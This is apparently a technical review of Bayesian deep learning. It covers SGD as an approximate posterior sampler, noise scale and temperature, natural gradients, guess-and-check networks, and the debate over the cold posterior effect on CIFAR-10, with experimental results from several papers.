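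Another approach is to use a sampler that doesn't need noise of a particular strength. Microcanonical Langevin dynamics moves the parameters at constant speed, and the gradient changes only their direction of travel. Random turns of any strength leave the long-run distribution unchanged, as long as they are equally strong in all directions. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, therefore relied on minibatch noise for all the random turns and added no other noise.

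The method worked when the gradient noise was equal in all directions. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths, its relative squared bias in the second moments was 0.003, compared with 0.033 for SGLD. When the noise varied between directions, its bias rose to 0.245, worse than SGLD's 0.184. Sommer and colleagues then rescaled each parameter by a running estimate of its gradient noise, which cut the bias to 0.038.

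On small regression tasks, the rescaled sampler nearly matched its full-batch counterpart when both made the same number of passes through the data. It did worse when both took the same number of steps, which fits the calculation above. Larger networks also needed a rule that rejects steps with unusually large numerical errors. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of such chains on a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, classified 91.4% of test images correctly, compared with 90.0% for an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks. Nobody knows how close the chains came to the posterior.

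### The noise scale of ordinary training

Without the injected noise, SGLD is plain SGD. Smith and Le asked what strength of continuous noise would reproduce its random part.

Let F be the covariance matrix of the loss gradients of single examples, whose entry along one direction is s². If the batch consists of B different examples out of N, the noise in one step has covariance (ε²/N)(N/B − 1)F. The factor N/B − 1 makes it vanish when the batch is the whole training set. Now suppose that a continuous process has noise of covariance gF per unit of time. One step of SGD corresponds to a time of ε/N, over which this noise contributes (ε/N)gF. The two are equal if

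g = ε(N/B − 1) ≈ εN/B

Smith and Le call g the noise scale. With momentum m it becomes εN/(B(1 − m)). In Langevin dynamics the noise variance is 2T per unit of time, so SGD has a temperature of gs²/2 along a direction with gradient variance s². This temperature equals the ratio of the two noises in SGLD.

If the noise scale determines test accuracy, the best batch size should be proportional to the learning rate and to the number of training examples. Smith and Le tested this with a network of 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images, using momentum of 0.9 and no weight decay. With a learning rate of 1, training on batches of 30 gave clearly higher test accuracy than training on full batches after about a thousand updates. The network failed to train with batches smaller than about 10. After 10,000 updates, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size.

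The peak moved as predicted:

- The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. Above a learning rate of about 3 the peak accuracy fell, which Smith and Le attribute to steps too coarse for the continuous description.
- It was proportional to the training set size above about 20,000 examples.
- It was proportional to 1/(1 − m) when they varied the momentum.

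Smith and Le interpret the peak in test accuracy as the best balance between the gradient, which drives the parameters towards deep minima, and the noise, which drives them towards wide ones. The scaling rules don't test this interpretation, because they depend only on the size of the noise. If the noise helped for some unrelated reason, the best batch size would still be proportional to εN.

Training without weight decay is a bigger problem for the Bayesian reading, because the network then has no prior and so no proper posterior, like the earlier linear classifier. Smith and Le's measurements after 10,000 updates describe one moment in a run, not a long-run distribution. When they added weight decay with λ = 0.1, most of the gap between small and full batches closed. The full-batch network then had slightly lower accuracy than the small-batch network without weight decay, but its test cross-entropy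 was lower and no longer rose late in training. This prior is weak, with a standard deviation of about 3 for each weight, so its large effect suggests that minibatch noise had been making up for the missing weight decay.

### Too hot in some directions, too cold in others

Smith and Le note that SGD would be Langevin dynamics if F were the same in every direction and at every point, but F varies with both. In a quadratic bowl, the long-run variance of SGD along a direction with curvature c is εs²/(2Bc). When the predictions are correct, s² = c and the variance is ε/(2B) regardless of the curvature. SGD therefore spreads equally far in all directions, whereas the posterior is narrower in directions with higher curvature.

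The table uses the earlier setup of 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. It leaves out weight decay and the discretisation bias.

| Curvature c | Posterior standard deviation | SGD standard deviation | Temperature of SGD | Temperature of SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045 | 0.022 | 25 | 26 |
| 0.04 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 1.025 |

SGLD's effective temperature is too high in every direction, but only slightly too high in shallow ones. SGD's is too high in steep directions and much too low in shallow ones, where it understates the uncertainty.

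Mandt and colleagues worked out when SGD can nevertheless serve as an approximate posterior sampler. They assume that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, that the gradient noise there is Gaussian with constant covariance, and that the steps are small enough to treat SGD as a continuous process. SGD at a constant learning rate then settles into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. The single learning rate that brings this distribution closest to the posterior in KL divergence makes the temperatures average to one over all directions. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance does better, since it can give every direction the right temperature. Momentum changes the overall size of the distribution but not its shape.

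This theory covers only one basin. Mandt and colleagues justify the quadratic assumption by noting that escaping a deep minimum takes exponentially long. Smith and Le's claim is about which basin the parameters end up in, and how the noise varies with position affects that.

To see the effect, repeat the earlier calculation of the probability current for one parameter, but let the temperature T(w) vary with position. The noise now contributes −(Tρ)′ to the current instead of −Tρ′, and a current of zero gives

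ρ(w) ∝ (1/T(w)) exp(−∫ C′(w)/T(w) dw)

Suppose two minima have the same depth and curvature, with a barrier of height 10 between them. Langevin dynamics visits them equally often in the long run, because the barrier's height cancels out. If the temperature is instead 1 on the first minimum's side of the barrier and 2 on the other side, the height no longer cancels, and the formula gives the first minimum about 210 times as many samples.

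Gradient noise tends to be stronger where the loss is more sharply curved, so SGD has a higher effective temperature in sharp basins and leaves them more easily. SGD's preference for flat minima therefore does not show that it samples minima in proportion to their evidence.

The noise also shrinks when a classifier fits its training labels. If a two-class model gives every training label a probability of 0.99, the variance of the per-example gradients is proportional to 0.01², while the curvature is proportional to 0.01 × 0.99, so s² is about a hundredth of c. SGD's temperature is then a hundredth of its value in the table, and SGLD overheats correspondingly less.

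### Natural gradients

Smith, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space*, found an optimiser whose minibatch noise already has nearly the right covariance for posterior sampling. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly the predicted label probabilities change with the parameters. Where those probabilities are correct, the Fisher information equals both the curvature of the mean loss and the covariance of the gradients.

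Along one direction, this means dividing the gradient by c. The long-run variance becomes ε/(2Bc), which has the same dependence on curvature as the posterior. The temperature is

T = εN/(2B)

in all directions. In the earlier example this is 25, and batches of 2,500 instead of 100 would bring it to 1. The theorem requires a learning rate near zero, batches that are large but much smaller than the training set, correct predicted probabilities on the training inputs, and parameters that stay near a minimum. Away from minima the Fisher information changes with position, and the authors give correction terms for this, which they did not test.

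The formula predicts the best batch size with no free parameter, and it did well in small tests. For a logistic regression with two weights and 1,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 50 give T = 1, and the covariance of the samples nearly matched that of the Laplace approximation. A network with 40 hidden units was trained on 1,024 MNIST images, each reduced to ten random features. Its prediction, averaged over 500 samples, had the lowest test cross-entropy at a batch size of 64, where T = 1. With 4,096 images the best batch size was 256, again at T = 1. With 16,384 images the test cross-entropy was almost flat around its minimum. In a convolutional network with 3,490 parameters, the averaged prediction got rapidly worse above T = 1.

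In the same experiment, the test cross-entropy of a single sample from the network with 40 hidden units always rose as the batches got smaller and the temperature higher. This counts against the idea that one noisy sample beats the minimiser, although noise did help the average over many samples.

### Do SGD and Bayesian sampling find the same functions?

One can also ignore the parameters and compare the predictions of SGD with those of a posterior sampler. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did this for two-class tasks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They defined a function as the list of labels a network assigns to a fixed test set. For each combination of architecture and training set, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each when it first classified every training example correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

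On the Bayesian side, they asked how often each function would appear if you drew weights at random from the initialisation distribution and kept only those that fit the training set. Sampling this way is impractical for a large training set, so they used a Gaussian process, which describes the functions computed by infinitely wide random networks.

The two probabilities agreed well for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for images, film reviews and radar data, and for Adam and several other variants of SGD. Among functions that fit the training set, the Bayesian probability varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The few most probable functions had low test error and were the ones SGD usually found. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise mainly because of the way weights map to functions, and that the choice of optimiser has a secondary effect.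 For instance, the batch size changed the probabilities somewhat, and a change in learning rate could compensate for it, as the noise scale would suggest.

Their posterior is the all-or-nothing version from the discussion of copied minima, in which depth plays no part, rather than the one at T = 1. It also uses the Gaussian process in place of the actual finite network. Even with agreement over so many orders of magnitude, the probability of any one function can be off by a factor of ten. The experiment therefore supports a limited version of Smith and Le's idea. SGD tends to find functions that occupy a large volume of parameter space, but it does not necessarily sample the Bayesian posterior.

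### Guessing the weights

When the training set is tiny, one can sample exactly from this kind of posterior. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew random weights until a network classified all of its training examples correctly. This "guess-and-check" procedure uses no gradients, has no temperature to set and cannot get stuck behind loss barriers. Every accepted network is an independent posterior sample under a uniform prior.

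The probability that random weights fit the data is the evidence for this all-or-nothing likelihood, and the average number of guesses needed is one divided by it. Fitting ten two-class examples with arbitrary labels takes about a thousand guesses. With an evidence of e⁻³⁰, like that of the learner in the previous section that predicted 800 labels one at a time, fitting the data would take about 10¹³. The comparison is therefore feasible only with few examples. In those cases, the guessed networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues conclude that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

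Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, dispute part of this. They also compared guessed and SGD-trained networks that fit a small training set, but varied width and depth separately. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, which they attribute to SGD rather than the architecture. Greater depth hurt generalisation about equally in guessed and trained networks. For matrix factorisation, a common stand-in for networks in theoretical work, there is now a proof that guess-and-check generalises worse as width grows, while gradient descent does not degrade in the same way. But in that model depth improves the guesses, so the effect of depth seems to vary with the problem.

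Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove in October 2026 that guessed networks can generalise if a small network explains the data. They draw the weights uniformly, within fixed limits, from all settings that fit the training data to a given precision. Suppose the large network has width W and depth D, and that a network of width w and depth d reproduces the true function closely. With n training examples, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most of order

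wdWD/n

up to logarithms and constants. The proof builds many large networks out of the small one by embedding it in the large architecture and letting the weights vary within a range that barely changes the output. Together these copies occupy so much volume that a random draw is unlikely to land on a poor network that also fits the data. This is the evidence argument again, with a small network in the role of the wide basin.

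The guarantee is weak for realistic sizes. If the large network has width W = 1,000 and depth D = 10, and the small one has width w = 10 and depth d = 3, then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. With 100 input features and a precision of 0.01, the logarithms raise this to about eight million examples, not counting a constant that also grows with the number of inputs and outputs. If some labels are wrong, the error bound is roughly W times the fraction of wrong labels, so at width 1,000 it guarantees nothing unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The bound also grows in proportion to the width, so it gives no reason to expect guessed networks to improve as they get wider.

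## A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10: is temperature one better than the minimiser?

Guess-and-check works only with a handful of training examples. Two groups have sampled the posterior of a realistic image classifier, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and reached opposite conclusions about T = 1. A ResNet-20 is a convolutional network with 20 layers and about 270,000 weights, with shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes.

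### Worse than ordinary training

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used Langevin dynamics with momentum on minibatches of 128 images. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1, so λ = 1. The run lasted 1,500 epochs, or passes through the training set. From epoch 150 on, the step size followed 50-epoch cycles. Each cycle began with large steps, which let the chain move far, and ended with steps close to zero, which reduce both the discretisation bias and the effect of minibatch noise. They saved the network at the end of each of the 27 cycles and averaged the networks' predictions.

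Ordinary SGD with weight decay, run for 200 epochs, classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. The average of the 27 samples at T = 1 classified only 88.2% correctly. Accuracy and cross-entropy both improved clearly once T fell below 1/10, and the improvement held down to T = 10⁻⁴, where the average beat the single SGD network. The group called this the cold posterior effect. They also found it in a network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, where the best temperatures lay between 0.01 and 0.2.

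Sampling at T = 1/10 counts every training example ten times. If the prior and the likelihood are right, no prediction has a lower expected log loss than the posterior average at T = 1. So if a colder average consistently predicts better, something is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the sampler. Many earlier papers had used temperatures below one without drawing attention to it. In one sampler from 2016, the low temperature was an implementation mistake.

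The SGD network does not minimise the sampler's cost, because its weight decay of 0.002 on the mean loss corresponds to λ of at least 100, a far stronger prior than the sampler's. In a separate experiment, Wenzel and colleagues gave SGD and the sampler the same cost and varied the number of training images. The minimiser had much worse test cross-entropy than the average at T = 1 with few images, but better with many, as one would expect if more data removes sampling's advantage. On the film reviews, however, the average at T = 1 got worse faster than the minimiser as the training set shrank, so the pattern is not general.

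### Checking the sampler

The most obvious explanation is an inaccurate sampler, so Wenzel and colleagues tested theirs in several ways. At equilibrium the momentum has a known Gaussian distribution, so its average energy gives the sampler's actual temperature. They measured this "kinetic temperature" separately for 132 groups of weights and counted how many fell within the range that should contain 99% of them. They also measured the "configurational temperature", the average of w·∇C(w)/p, which should equal T by the same integration by parts that limited the rise in a convex cost.

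The table shows the results at T = 1 without the step-size cycles or without the separate step sizes for each layer (preconditioning).

| Sampler | Groups in the 99% range | Configurational temperature | Test accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles and preconditioning | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% |
| Cycles only | 97.7% | 1.02 | 88.5% |
| Preconditioning only | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% |
| Neither | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% |

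The worst sampler ran about 70% too hot and lost little more than one percentage point of accuracy. A remaining temperature error of a few per cent therefore can't explain the four-point gap to SGD. But a chain that never left its first basin would pass both checks, so they don't test whether the sampler visits basins in proportion to their evidence.

As a control, the group generated synthetic data from fully connected networks with one to three layers of ten units, drawing the weights from the prior. T = 1 must then be the best temperature on average, so a cold posterior effect would have exposed a fault in the sampler. They compared their sampler with Hamiltonian (also called hybrid) Monte Carlo. The two methods agreed closely, and both predicted best at T = 1. This confirms the theory when the prior is right, but networks this small may not have the barriers that a ResNet-20 has.

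Minibatch noise did not explain the effect either. The best temperature was below one for every batch size from 32 to 256, and the smallest batches, which have the noisiest gradients, gave the best cross-entropy. The effect also did not come from averaging only 27 samples. At T = 1 the average had a test cross-entropy of 0.358, and the group estimated that infinitely many samples would lower it only to 0.341, still worse than the colder averages.

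### Sixty million epochs

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) replaced the minibatch sampler with full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC gives every weight a random velocity and then lets the parameters slide over the cost surface without friction for a fixed time. Exact motion would conserve the total energy, which is the sum of cost and kinetic energy. Numerical simulation changes it slightly, and a Metropolis test corrects for this. At T = 1 the sampler always accepts an end point with lower total energy, and accepts one whose energy is higher by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE). Like MALA, HMC has the exact posterior as its long-run distribution, but each proposal travels much further.

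How long the sampler should travel between samples depends on the shape of the posterior. If the posterior is a Gaussian with the same width in every direction, each weight oscillates about its mean. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on its starting velocity, so the new sample is independent of the old one. The group set the travel time to a quarter of the period under the prior, because most weights vary about as much in the posterior as in the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, one sample takes 70,248 steps, each of which needs the gradient on the whole training set.

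They ran three chains on 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning, and each sample took about an hour. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept 240. The whole computation took the equivalent of more than 60 million epochs of SGD, compared with 1,500 in the earlier experiment.

They also left out the usual data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images. They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its minibatch, with filter response normalisation, which uses only the image itself. With these changes, the likelihood is proper and the posterior is well defined. They used 40,960 of the training images so that the data would divide evenly among the processors.

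The next table compares the posterior average from HMC with other methods on the same data. All samplers ran at T = 1. The last column shows how often each method predicted the same class as HMC.

| Method | Test accuracy | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) |
| Momentum sampler with step-size cycles | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% |
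| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% |
| Sampler of Wenzel and colleagues | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | 86.5% | 88.8% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% |

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately in the ordinary way from different random weights, without posterior sampling. The starting weights and training procedure, not the basin's evidence, determine which basin each network settles in, and the ensemble ignores the scatter within basins. Yet the ensemble's predictions were as close to HMC's as SGLD's were. HMC beat a single SGD network by six percentage points, and the ensemble beat it by five. Most of the gain therefore comes from averaging different networks, and only about one point comes from anything specific to the posterior.

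Sampling does not always gain that last point of accuracy over a deep ensemble. Sommer and colleagues compared the two on a vision transformer with 22 million weights, classifying images from a small subset of ImageNet. The deep ensemble got 76.9% right, their own sampler 77.3%, and two older minibatch samplers 75.8% and 76.4%.

HMC also did badly on test images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects. The HMC average classified 70.9% of them correctly, about the same as one SGD network and well below the deep ensemble (77.0%) and SGLD (78.8%). Izmailov and colleagues suggest that improved accuracy on corrupted images may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

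### Did the chains converge?

Izmailov and colleagues tested convergence with a statistic called R̂. It compares the variance of samples pooled from all chains with the variance within single chains, and it is close to 1 if the chains sample the same distribution. About 91% of the predicted class probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test set had an R̂ below 1.1, a common cutoff. Most individual weights did too, but some had a very large R̂, so the chains had settled in different parts of parameter space.

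The chains' weights may differ only because hidden units are swapped, but it is a problem if their predictions differ too. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) re-examined the published samples. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% of the images under some corruptions. Simulated chains made by resampling the first chain agreed on more than 94% of images in every case. The limited number of samples therefore cannot explain all of the disagreement, and more chains would probably find predictions that none of these three produced.

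Even the largest computation of this kind did not test whether samples visit basins in proportion to their evidence. Each chain apparently explored one large connected region. The predictions varied widely within it, which suggests that the region is much more varied than a single quadratic bowl.

### One sample, an average, or a colder average

The two experiments appear to contradict each other mainly because three comparisons are easy to confuse.

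| Comparison | Wenzel and colleagues, with augmentation | Izmailov and colleagues, without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| One sample at T = 1 and one SGD network | Sample almost certainly worse | Sample worse |
| Average at T = 1 and one SGD network | 88.2% and 92.2% | 89.6% and 83.4% |
| Average at T = 1 and colder averages | Colder is better | T = 1 is better |

Smith and Le's claim concerns the first row. Neither group gives an accuracy for single samples on CIFAR-10, but the other results from both suggest that one sample does worse than SGD. In the first experiment, 27 samples together reached only 88.2%, so one alone is very unlikely to have matched SGD's 92.2%. The excess cross-entropy of an average over k samples shrinks roughly as 1/k. It was 0.017 for 27 samples, which implies about 0.46 for one sample and a total cross-entropy of about 0.8. The 1/k rule is reliable only for large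 k, so this is a rough estimate, but one sample was clearly much worse than the average.

Izmailov and colleagues write that HMC samples are "individually inferior to SGD solutions" and that only averaging makes them strong. Their figures are for a fully connected network on MNIST. On ordinary test digits, single samples, averages and SGD all did about equally well. On digits with heavy added noise, SGD classified nearly 60% correctly, while a single sample at T = 1 classified only about 20% correctly. At T = 0.001, HMC did about as well as SGD.

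They attribute the weakness of single samples to a poorer fit to the training data. This is the rise in loss within a basin, which is considerable for a network of this size. If the data determined only a tenth of a ResNet-20's weights well, a sample's mean training loss would be 0.27 above the minimiser's under the quadratic approximation. Individual samples also tend to be overconfident. For some CIFAR-10 test images, some samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others near 0, although the average over all samples was well calibrated.

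Other papers also make it hard to see how single samples perform. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024), for instance, plots training accuracy for single samples but test accuracy for averages of eight, so comparing the two curves reveals little about whether a single sample generalises better than a minimiser.

The cold average that beat SGD in the first experiment was probably in effect an average of 27 minimisers, similar to a deep ensemble. In a quadratic bowl, a sample's energy for a network with 270,000 weights exceeds the minimum by about 135,000 at T = 1 but only by about 14 at T = 10⁻⁴, so each of the 27 networks is close to a minimiser at the lower temperature.

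### Flipped and shifted images

Data augmentation is the most obvious difference between the experiments. Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without it. The table shows the test accuracy of the average.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
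| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four points with augmentation, whichever normalisation the network used, and lowered it without augmentation. Cross-entropy followed the same pattern.

Augmentation probably matters because the loss counts each photograph as one observation, even though the network trains on many versions of it. The software flips each photograph at random and shifts it by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 possible versions, and the loss averages over them. If every version were an independent observation, the right posterior would be roughly the one at T = 1/162. Versions of the same photograph provide much less information than different photographs would, so each photograph should count as somewhere between 1 and 162 observations. An earlier sampler had used T = 1/5 for roughly this reason.

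Wenzel and colleagues reject this kind of correction. They argue that averaging the log-probability over versions gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a proper model with random versions, and that the result can be read as the exact posterior of that model under a different prior. On this view, the number of examples should remain N.

They also ran their sampler without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy peaked at 87.8% at T ≈ 0.02, compared with 87.1% at T = 1, and the cross-entropies were practically equal. They describe the result as slightly inconclusive. It conflicts with the rerun, where cooling the same kind of network lowered accuracy by more than three points, but in both cases the large benefit of cooling disappears without augmentation.

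The film reviews were their main example of a cold posterior effect without augmentation, but this evidence has weakened. Izmailov and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and reached 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with about 81% in the original paper. They then ran HMC on the same network at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss, and only calibration was slightly better at colder temperatures. They did not run this comparison on CIFAR-10, so the evidence about temperature for the ResNet-20 still comes from minibatch samplers.

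But augmentation can't be the whole explanation. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) constructed several models whose likelihood properly includes augmentation. The cold posterior effect persisted in all of them, though it should have disappeared if an invalid likelihood were its only cause. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022) reports that augmentation slightly reduced the effect on astronomical images, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10.

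Augmentation also affects which method one would choose in practice. T = 1 beat a minimiser trained without augmentation, the technique that helps the minimiser most. SGD reached 83.4% without augmentation and 92.2% with it. The best HMC average was 89.6%, below SGD with augmentation, although the networks and training sets differed somewhat.

### Labels that are too clean

A classifier's likelihood also makes an assumption about label noise. A predicted probability of 0.7 that a photograph shows a cat implies that a second person labelling it might well choose something else, which rarely happens on CIFAR-10. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue that common priors greatly overestimate this noise in datasets with high-quality labels. Cooling makes the model act as if a second label for the same image would add little information, which is closer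 to what people believe about such datasets. Cooling is exactly equivalent to changing the prior only in Gaussian process regression, so for a classifier it is a rough substitute for a better model.

In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Laurence Aitchison attributes the low noise to the way people build datasets. Suppose the creators keep a photograph only if S people independently give it the same label. If the model gives that label probability p for one person, the probability that all S people choose it is p^S. This multiplies the example's log-likelihood by S, just as tempering the likelihood at T = 1/S would. For such data, a cold posterior would therefore be closer to the correct one than the posterior at T = 1.

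Aitchison tested this by replacing some CIFAR-10 labels with noisy ones. At low noise, the usual cold posterior effect appeared. As the noise increased, the effect vanished and then reversed, so that warmer posteriors did better. He argues that an unsuitable prior on the weights should not produce this pattern, because label noise would not change the fault in the prior.

The rerun without augmentation is a problem for the explanation in its pure form, because it used the same curated labels and cooling did not help. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) offer a way to combine the two accounts in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, showing that augmentation changes how much label noise the model assumes. Each version of an image counts as only a fraction of an observation, so the model treats its label as less certain than it is, and cooling restores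 the certainty. Their noisy Dirichlet model, which sets the label noise explicitly, showed no cold posterior effect even with augmentation.

This is the best single account of the CIFAR-10 results, since it explains both why augmentation creates the effect and why noisy labels remove it. The question is still open, though, because the literature review by Arbel and colleagues reports that modelling label noise correctly only partly reduces the effect, and that some models still show it after allowing for augmentation.

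The effect also appears in settings without curated labels. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies Bayesian Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to estimate the value of its actions. It compared five temperatures on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 50 runs per setting, and colder posteriors clearly performed better. But the paper uses a Gaussian likelihood in at least one task, and there a preference for low T may mean only that the assumed noise was too large.

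### An unsuitable prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior most. When they drew random weights for the ResNet-20 from their standard Gaussian prior, each resulting classifier assigned almost all the training images to the same few classes. This prior poorly matches most people's beliefs about photographs, and the training data have to overcome it.

The best temperature remained well below one for every variance of the Gaussian prior tested. In fully connected networks, greater width or depth lowered it further, which would fit a prior whose faults grow with the size of the network. But larger networks are also harder to sample accurately, so sampling error could also explain this trend.

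Izmailov and colleagues found little sign of a bad prior once they removed data augmentation. HMC averages beat SGD at every prior variance they tested. On the film reviews, accuracy was 86.9% with a logistic prior, which allows large weights more often than a Gaussian does, and 86.6% with a Gaussian prior. They conclude that the architecture shapes the distribution over functions much more than the details of the weight prior do.

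Other sampling experiments found that the prior matters more. According to Arbel and colleagues, heavy-tailed priors such as the Laplace and Student-t distributions reduce the cold posterior effect. These priors penalise a few large weights less heavily than a Gaussian would.

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds a condition to all explanations that attribute the cold posterior effect to the prior or the likelihood. A wrong model can make the posterior overfit or underfit, and cooling helps only if it underfits, because cooling tightens the fit to the training data. This would explain why the effect appears in some tasks with unrealistic priors and not in others. It is also consistent with the effect under data augmentation, where giving each version of an image too little weight leads to underfitting.

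### Which approximation?

An inaccurate sampler can produce a cold posterior effect even if the model is right. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that extra heat from finite steps and minibatch noise may be a cause, and lowering T would offset some of that heat. In their comparison without augmentation, the sampler of Wenzel and colleagues was about two points less accurate than HMC at T = 1, so the choice of sampler matters. But plain SGLD came within 0.3 points of HMC, and the earlier tests of temperature and batch size suggest that inaccurate sampling is not the main cause on augmented CIFAR-10.

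The case for blaming inaccurate inference is stronger for approximations that take less compute. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared approximate posteriors with a single SGD network and also varied the prior. They tested seven methods with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, although the Laplace approximation worked with only some of these. They left out data augmentation to avoid confounding the comparison, and averaged three runs per setting.

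For a given method and dataset, accuracy hardly depended on the prior at any temperature, and the choice of method mattered much more. The two methods that fit an independent Gaussian to each weight needed strong cooling. The accuracy of the Laplace approximation also depended strongly on temperature, but its other measures did so less consistently. Among the methods that train groups of networks, those that push the networks' predictions apart did slightly better at low temperatures, while those that push the weights apart hardly changed with temperature.

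Since there was no augmentation, something else must have caused the effect in the Gaussian methods. Cheng and colleagues point to a 2026 result by Odgers and colleagues, which shows that independent Gaussians can overestimate how much predictions vary, and that cooling partly corrects this. The effect would then come from the approximation, and the exact posterior might not need cooling.

The study doesn't show that priors are unimportant. The earlier evidence for heavy-tailed priors came from minibatch samplers, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. In that earlier work, too, the prior made little difference when the researchers approximated the posterior with independent Gaussians. Plausibly, the prior matters only when inference is good enough, because a crude approximation hides its effect. Cheng and colleagues also kept the scale of each prior fixed and tested no architecture-specific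 priors.

They advise practitioners to choose the approximation first, then tune the temperature on validation data, and only then choose among simple priors. They favour methods that train groups of networks, at a low temperature.
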